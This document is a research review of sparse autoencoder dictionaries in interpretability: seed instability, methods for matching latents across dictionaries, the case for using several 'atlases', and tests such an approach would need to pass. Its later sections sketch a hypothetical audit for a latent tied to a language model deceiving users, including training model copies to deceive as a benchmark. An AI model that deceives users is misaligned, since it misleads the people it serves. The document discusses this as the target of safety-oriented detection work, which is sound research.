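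Matryoshka training also hasn't ended the need to choose between dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 uses it but still comes in several versions. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of SAE instability whose main figures all come from Gemma Scope 2, lists versions with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, each at three levels of sparsity.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, combine nesting with selection. They score each latent in the smallest dictionary by how much it affects the language model's predictions:

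score = |strength of the latent × slope of the model's loss along its direction|

A latent's score on a token is its activation multiplied by the change in loss per unit moved along its direction, so an activation of 3 and a change of 0.02 per unit give a score of 0.06. The method compares latents by a score near the top of each latent's range over many tokens. It keeps the smallest group of latents that accounts for 90% of the total, copies the group's encoder directions into a new SAE, and trains everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds, about 0.3% of a dictionary of 65,536.

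SAEs built around this core of 197 latents did better on absorption and on the RAVEL editing test, though their label scores dropped sharply when few latents were active. Each new SAE inherited the core's encoder directions and could not change them, so the seven runs did not find these latents independently. But fixing directions does not by itself make them useful. When Martin-Linares and Ling gave an SAE 197 random directions instead, the trained SAE hardly used them.

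### Translating between dictionaries

Translating between dictionaries starts with matching their latents. The simplest method compares the latents' directions and needs no text. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) used it to match latents between layers. Directions become less comparable as layers get further apart, and two latents with the same direction may fire on different text.

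A second method compares when latents fire. This works across layers, but it can miss latents that respond to similar text without firing on exactly the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, address this with optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. They describe each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by strength. To compare latents from two layers, they look up the activations of all these tokens in one of the layers, so that every token has a position in the same space. The distance between latents i and j is then

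D(i, j) = smallest possible Σ πₚq cₚq

where cₚq is the cost of moving from token p to token q, and πₚq is the weight moved between them.

In a simple example, the tokens lie on a line. Latent A has weight 0.75 at position 0 and 0.25 at position 4. Latent B fires on the same two tokens with the weights reversed, and latent C has weight 0.75 at position 1 and 0.25 at position 5. Turning A into B means moving a weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4, which gives a total of 2 (weight times distance). Turning A into C means moving all the weight by 1, which gives a total of 1. A is therefore closer to C than to B, even though A and C never fire on the same token.

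Cao and colleagues matched latents between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B and had a language model rate whether the descriptions in each pair were similar. It rated 59% of the pairs from optimal transport as similar, against about 20% of those from the better of two direction-based methods. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were much closer, at 68% and 66%. The test somewhat favours optimal transport, because the descriptions and that method's matches are both based on the tokens on which a latent fires. Cao and colleagues compared different layers rather than different seeds, so we don't yet know how much their method would improve comparisons between training runs.

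### Substituting one latent for another

A good translation should also preserve the model's predictions. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing latents in one layer with their matches from the other and measuring the language model's prediction loss. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the loss was 2.74784 with matches from optimal transport and 2.74774 with matches by cosine similarity. The losses differed by only 0.0001, although one method had found almost three times as many similar pairs as the other. Averaging the loss over all tokens probably hides most of the effect of replacing a few latents that seldom fire.

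Li's test on image models is more sensitive because it compares the effect of removing a latent with the effect of removing its match. In the controls, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. Among pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, 59%, 79% or 89% passed, depending on the setting. No pair below that threshold passed in any setting. The usual threshold of 0.7 therefore excluded only pairs that failed the test, but up to two in five of the remaining pairs were not interchangeable.

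Running every such test through the whole model takes a lot of computation. Li found that comparing what the two latents add to the layer itself is usually enough. This wrongly predicted the result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. The comparison can still fail when later layers turn a small difference between what the latents add into a large one, as happened with one pair and again when that pair was tested on new images.

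A latent that matches no single latent in the second SAE might correspond to several of them together. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the first latent's contribution. This raised the number of passing pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 in the most favourable setting. Depending on the setting, 544 to 2,048 latents had no close match, and at most 11 of them passed this way.

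That result limits how useful a shared subspace is. Even if a second dictionary covers the same subspace with different directions, a combination of its latents must also be active in the right places and at the right strengths to reproduce a latent from the first. If language models behave like these image models, a finding that rests on an orphan latent usually cannot be translated into another dictionary, either as one latent or as a fixed combination of many.

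## What would an approach with several atlases need to show?

The case for using several atlases can rest on any of three claims, which have different practical consequences. If each atlas covers only part of the same structure, the atlases are worth merging. If they are equivalent descriptions of that structure, any one of them will do. If different purposes need different levels of detail, researchers have to choose an atlas for each task.

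### Incomplete, equivalent or suited to different jobs

Stitching, which Leask and colleagues used to compare dictionaries of different sizes, can help distinguish an incomplete atlas from an equivalent one. Copying an unmatched latent from atlas B into atlas A should lower A's reconstruction error if A lacks the information, and raise it if A already has the information in another form. In the month example, the dictionary with latents for January, May and September already reconstructs March exactly, so adding the other dictionary's March latent can only increase the error.

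The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found in larger SAEs support the view that a single dictionary is incomplete. It would be evidence against this view if adding more dictionaries stopped lowering the reconstruction error or helping to predict the model's behaviour. Finding latents in one dictionary that have no match in another isn't enough to show incompleteness, since each training run may also produce latents that reflect nothing in the model.

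Equivalence is a stronger claim because it requires lossless translation in both directions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use an analogy from classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. For SAEs, the evidence for equivalence is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fill similar subspaces from run to run, and Bhalla and colleagues expect several equally valid dictionaries wherever a concept lies on a curve. But in Li's image models, when a latent had no close match in the other SAE, there was almost never a combination of that SAE's latents that reproduced its effect. One effect that no combination can reproduce is enough to refute full equivalence for that pair of dictionaries.

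The claim about purposes has the most support from philosophers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has a "One True Decomposition", an assumption suggested by Sharkey and colleagues' description of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one. They can treat a nerve cell's firing as a simple event in one explanation and as the result of ion channels opening and closing in another. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, feature splitting is not necessarily a fault. Researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

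This claim is also testable. If it is true, the best dictionary size will depend on the task, and the ranking of sizes for each task will stay the same when researchers retrain the dictionaries with new seeds. If one dictionary performed best on every task, there would be no practical reason to keep the others.

Explanations can also conflict when they serve the same purpose. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The networks were small enough to search thoroughly. In one, 85 different subnetworks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates. These explanations answer the same question at the same level of detail but disagree about the intermediate steps, so a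 difference in purpose can't reconcile them. The number of explanations rose with network size but fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, so it is hard to predict how many a language model would have.

### What geometry asks of an atlas

In geometry, an atlas is a collection of flat charts that together cover a curved space. No single flat chart can cover a whole sphere without a tear, but two can if one omits only the north pole and the other only the south pole. Where the charts overlap, a rule translates positions on one into positions on the other. With the standard projection of a sphere of radius 1, a point at distance r from the centre of one chart lies at distance 1/r from the centre of the other, in the same direction. With three charts, A, B and C, translating from A to B and then to C must give the same result as translating directly from A to C.

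A collection of dictionaries lacks most of what makes a set of charts an atlas. Geometers can check that charts cover a sphere because they can define the sphere without them, but nobody has an independent list of what a language model represents against which to check the dictionaries. Geometers also know where each chart applies, whereas a dictionary doesn't indicate that its "starts with L" latent fails on "lion". Translation rules between dictionaries have to be fitted, and even then nobody knows whether translating directly from one dictionary to another would give the same result as going through a third.

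*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) fits translation rules between different language models. It expresses a new model's features in terms of one labelled "Concept Atlas" built with SAEs, so researchers don't have to train and label a new SAE. One version allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. But any concept missing from the atlas will be missing from every translation, because all the models are translated into that same atlas.

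### Six tests

Published audits suggest six tests that a set of atlases should pass, although they don't present them as a single list.

An approach with several atlases would need to outperform a single larger dictionary. Five dictionaries of 16,384 latents should be compared with one SAE of 81,920. That SAE should have the same total number of active latents per token (L0), which is up to 160 for five SAEs with 32 active latents each. It should also get the same computing budget. The compute for a training step grows roughly with the number of latents, so training five small SAEs takes about as much compute as training one that is five times as wide on the same number of tokens. Earlier comparisons of ensembles with larger SAEs met only some of these conditions. Because averaging several SAEs improves reconstruction almost automatically, the comparison should also measure how well the atlas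 serves its purpose, such as how many known behaviours it helps to detect.

An approach with several atlases would need to show that translating between them preserves causal effects. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how well translation preserves an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each latent in one layer affects each latent in the next. Li trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia 70M from six seeds, wrote each latent of one seed as a sparse combination of another seed's latents, and used these combinations to translate the graph. On a scale where a perfect translation scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0, the combinations scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching.

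Readers of such a graph normally see only the latents active on the token in question. For that part of the graph, the translation scored 0.85 when it could use all the second seed's latents, but 0.47 when it could use only the active ones. Much of the loss came from latents that narrowly missed being active. Restoring the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Readers can therefore get different explanations of the same token from two atlases that contain much the same connections.

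Another of Li's results shows why this test should look at the model's output: a method can predict latents accurately and still predict the output poorly. Li compared two ways of predicting how removing one latent changes the latents in the next layer. The first had a median error of 0.12, and the second 0.74. But when Li put the predicted codes back into the model for a subject-verb agreement task, the first method predicted the change in output less accurately than the second, and less accurately than assuming no change at all.

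A translation should also allow for latents that split. Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent's activity among its counterparts instead of looking for a single partner. Suppose a latent in one dictionary splits into three in another that share its direction and have 50%, 30% and 20% of its squared activity. Their method can record those shares, whereas the best single partner has a firing similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71. They also derive confidence intervals for the shares. These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of test documents but not from the choice of seed, so they can't be used to predict what another dictionary would contain.

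*Conclusions that hold across seeds and sizes.* Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how far a conclusion depends on an analyst's reasonable choices. The study concerns circuits in GPT-2, not SAEs. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven settings, including the method for finding a circuit and the measure of its quality, and used a fixed rule to convert each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour was mainly in the early layers, and the next (28%) was that it was in the late layers. Some disagreements were only about the size of the circuit, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when size was left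 out of the statement and held fixed.

Mahale proposes accepting a conclusion only if enough of the defensible settings lead to it. The most lenient threshold is 80%, or at least four of five dictionaries. This standard suits claims about how the model works, such as the claim that it uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. It would be too strict for the finding that a certain direction affects the output, which remains true even if no other SAE learns that direction. Agreement doesn't prove a claim, since every dictionary may have the same exception for "lion".

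An approach with several atlases would need to outperform several random dictionaries searched in the same way. Five random dictionaries offer five times as many chances of a lucky match as one, so comparing the best of five trained SAEs with a single random dictionary would favour the trained SAEs. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses a simpler control, comparing the match between SAEs trained from different seeds with the match between two random dictionaries of the same size. For benchmark scores, frozen SAEs, in which only some of the parameters are trained, are a harder comparison than random dictionaries.

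An approach with several atlases would need a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing among them. A researcher who can pick the dictionary after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the preferred conclusion. Choosing the threshold afterwards allows similar freedom. In one of Li's settings for image models, 7.5% of matched latents had interchangeable effects under a strict limit on the error and 16.3% under a loose one. Li had fixed a limit between the two before measuring. The rule should specify the dictionaries, the threshold and what happens when the dictionaries disagree.

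*An estimate of what all of them miss.* Ecologists estimate how many species a survey has overlooked from how many it recorded only once or twice, and the same reasoning applies to latents. If m runs contain u₁ distinct latents that appear in exactly one run and u₂ that appear in exactly two, a standard lower estimate of the number still unseen is

((m − 1)/m) × u₁² / (2u₂)

With five runs, 4,000 latents seen once and 2,000 seen twice, the estimate is 3,200 unseen latents. This covers only latents that further runs would produce, including any that reflect nothing in the model, and leaves out concepts that SAEs never learn. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, some SAE designs found almost only the most frequent features, and combining them would still have missed most of the rare ones. A second estimate should therefore use a method other than SAEs, such as counting the concepts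 that probes can detect but that are missing from every atlas.

### What five searches gain and cost

Suppose a latent appears in 30% of training runs. If runs are independent, the chance that five runs all miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so at least one of the five finds it 83% of the time. But suppose also that the test for recognising the latent has a 5% chance of a false finding in each dictionary. Then the chance of at least one false finding in five dictionaries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Requiring agreement between dictionaries reduces both numbers:

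| Rule | Real latent found | False finding |
|---|---|---|
| Search one dictionary | 30% | 5% |
| At least one of five | 83% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 47% | 2% |
| At least three of five | 16% | 0.1% |

The table assumes that the test always recognises the real latent when a dictionary contains it. It also assumes that 5% is the chance of a false finding in a search of a whole dictionary. If each of 65,536 latents had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a single dictionary would produce over 3,000 false findings on average.

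Voting removes false findings, but it also removes rare latents. It is better to accept candidates from any of the five dictionaries and then test each one again on new texts. If a false candidate has a 5% chance of passing the second test, the chance of a false finding falls from 23% to about 1%, while the chance of finding the real latent stays at 83%.

It isn't safe to assume that latents recur independently, because they differ greatly in how reproducible they are. In one of Li's settings, 33% of latents had interchangeable matches in all four other SAEs, although equal and independent chances would give only about 3%. An average recurrence of 30% might likewise come from a few latents that nearly always recur and many that hardly ever do. Five runs would then find far fewer than 83% of the latents.

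False findings can also be correlated across atlases, which can make agreement among them misleading. If the deceptive examples in a test are all longer than the honest ones, a latent that responds to long texts may pass as a deception latent in every dictionary, and it will pass again on new texts with the same flaw.

### A hypothetical audit for deception

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model has a latent that is active when the model deceives someone. The auditor must first define deception. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Whether language models have intentions is controversial, so the auditor could use a practical substitute, such as questions that the model answers correctly in neutral conditions but incorrectly when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead. The test also needs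 examples of honest mistakes, fiction and role play, which can involve false statements without being deceptive.

Even then, a candidate latent might respond to withholding information in general rather than to deception. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits in a model. One hides the ability to write malware from a regulator, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis and tells the user to seek emergency care. All three conceal information, but only the first is clearly something to remove. The auditor should include such cases to tell the two kinds of latent apart.

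Before looking at any latents, the auditor writes down the definition, the texts, the passing score, the five dictionaries to search and one larger dictionary for comparison. The auditor sets the passing score by shuffling the labels on the texts, so that a search of one dictionary finds a passing latent by chance only 5% of the time. Suppose two of the five dictionaries contain a passing latent. If false findings were independent, at least two dictionaries would contain one by chance about 2% of the time. The result is therefore promising, and the auditor tests both latents on new texts.

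The next step is to remove each candidate from the model's activations. Suppose removing one lowers the share of deceptive answers from 40% to 25%, removing the other lowers it to 26%, and removing other latents of similar strength lowers it only to 39%. Both candidates then have a specific effect. To find out whether they represent the same concept, the auditor checks which answers changed. If one latent affects lies about the model's abilities and the other affects lies about prices, they are two partial detectors, and a label such as "deception" is too broad for either.

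Testing the other three dictionaries shows which of the three claims fits. If a combination of their latents has the same effect on the same prompts, the atlases may be equivalent in this respect. If no combination does, and copying a candidate into those dictionaries lowers their reconstruction error, those dictionaries are incomplete. If the larger dictionary contains a latent that works as well as both candidates together, this audit gives no reason to prefer several atlases.

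A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. A latent that appears in 30% of runs would be missing from all five dictionaries 17% of the time, and one that appears in 5% of runs would be missing 77% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, five empty searches rule out only latents that appear in more than about 45% of runs. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 dictionaries. Adding more dictionaries would not rule out a form of deception that SAEs never represent with a latent.

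To estimate how much deception the search misses, the auditor could train copies of the model to deceive in known ways and have a colleague repeat the search on them without knowing what to look for. If the colleague finds 12 of 20 such behaviours, the search misses roughly 40% of that kind of deception. Deception that arises in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

### Does pluralism make claims unfalsifiable?

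If one atlas has a deception latent and another doesn't, a pluralist could call them two perspectives, and then no result would count against either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of the field, so this would be a serious fault by its standard.

Researchers can accept several atlases without accepting contradictory predictions. If one atlas implies that a change to the activations will stop the model from misleading users and another implies that it won't, testing the change will refute one of them. Pluralism becomes an excuse only when researchers decide after the experiment which atlas was relevant. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixing the analysis in advance prevents "quietly searching the multiverse until one slice works". It still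 allows exploration, provided that researchers label it as such. For *PhysSAE*, the researchers stored a timestamped record of their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules before training the networks used to test their main claims.

The objection is stronger against claims of equivalence. With enough adjustable weights, a translation can make almost any two dictionaries look alike on the data used to fit it, so a claim of equivalence is close to unfalsifiable without safeguards. Li guarded against this by allowing only sparse combinations, scoring them on new text, and showing that they did better than random combinations of the same sparsity.

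### Is one good atlas cheaper?

Researchers could put their effort into training one better dictionary instead of several. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a method that significantly improves agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. If such methods succeed, most of the differences between runs might disappear, along with much of the reason for using several atlases.

Researchers can't tell whether an atlas is reproducible without training at least one more independently. *Aligned Training* cites related work that attributes the extra stability of archetypal SAEs to their shared starting point. Even a reproducible atlas can be incomplete, because independent runs can miss the same features.

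Most of the work would probably come after training. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so five would take about 60. Labelling five dictionaries and testing their latents could take much longer, though in an audit for one behaviour, only the candidates that pass its test need labels. Someone who already has a latent with a confirmed effect may have little use for four more atlases. The extra work is easier to justify when the conclusion is that a model lacks some feature, since a single atlas would miss the latent in the example 70% of the time.
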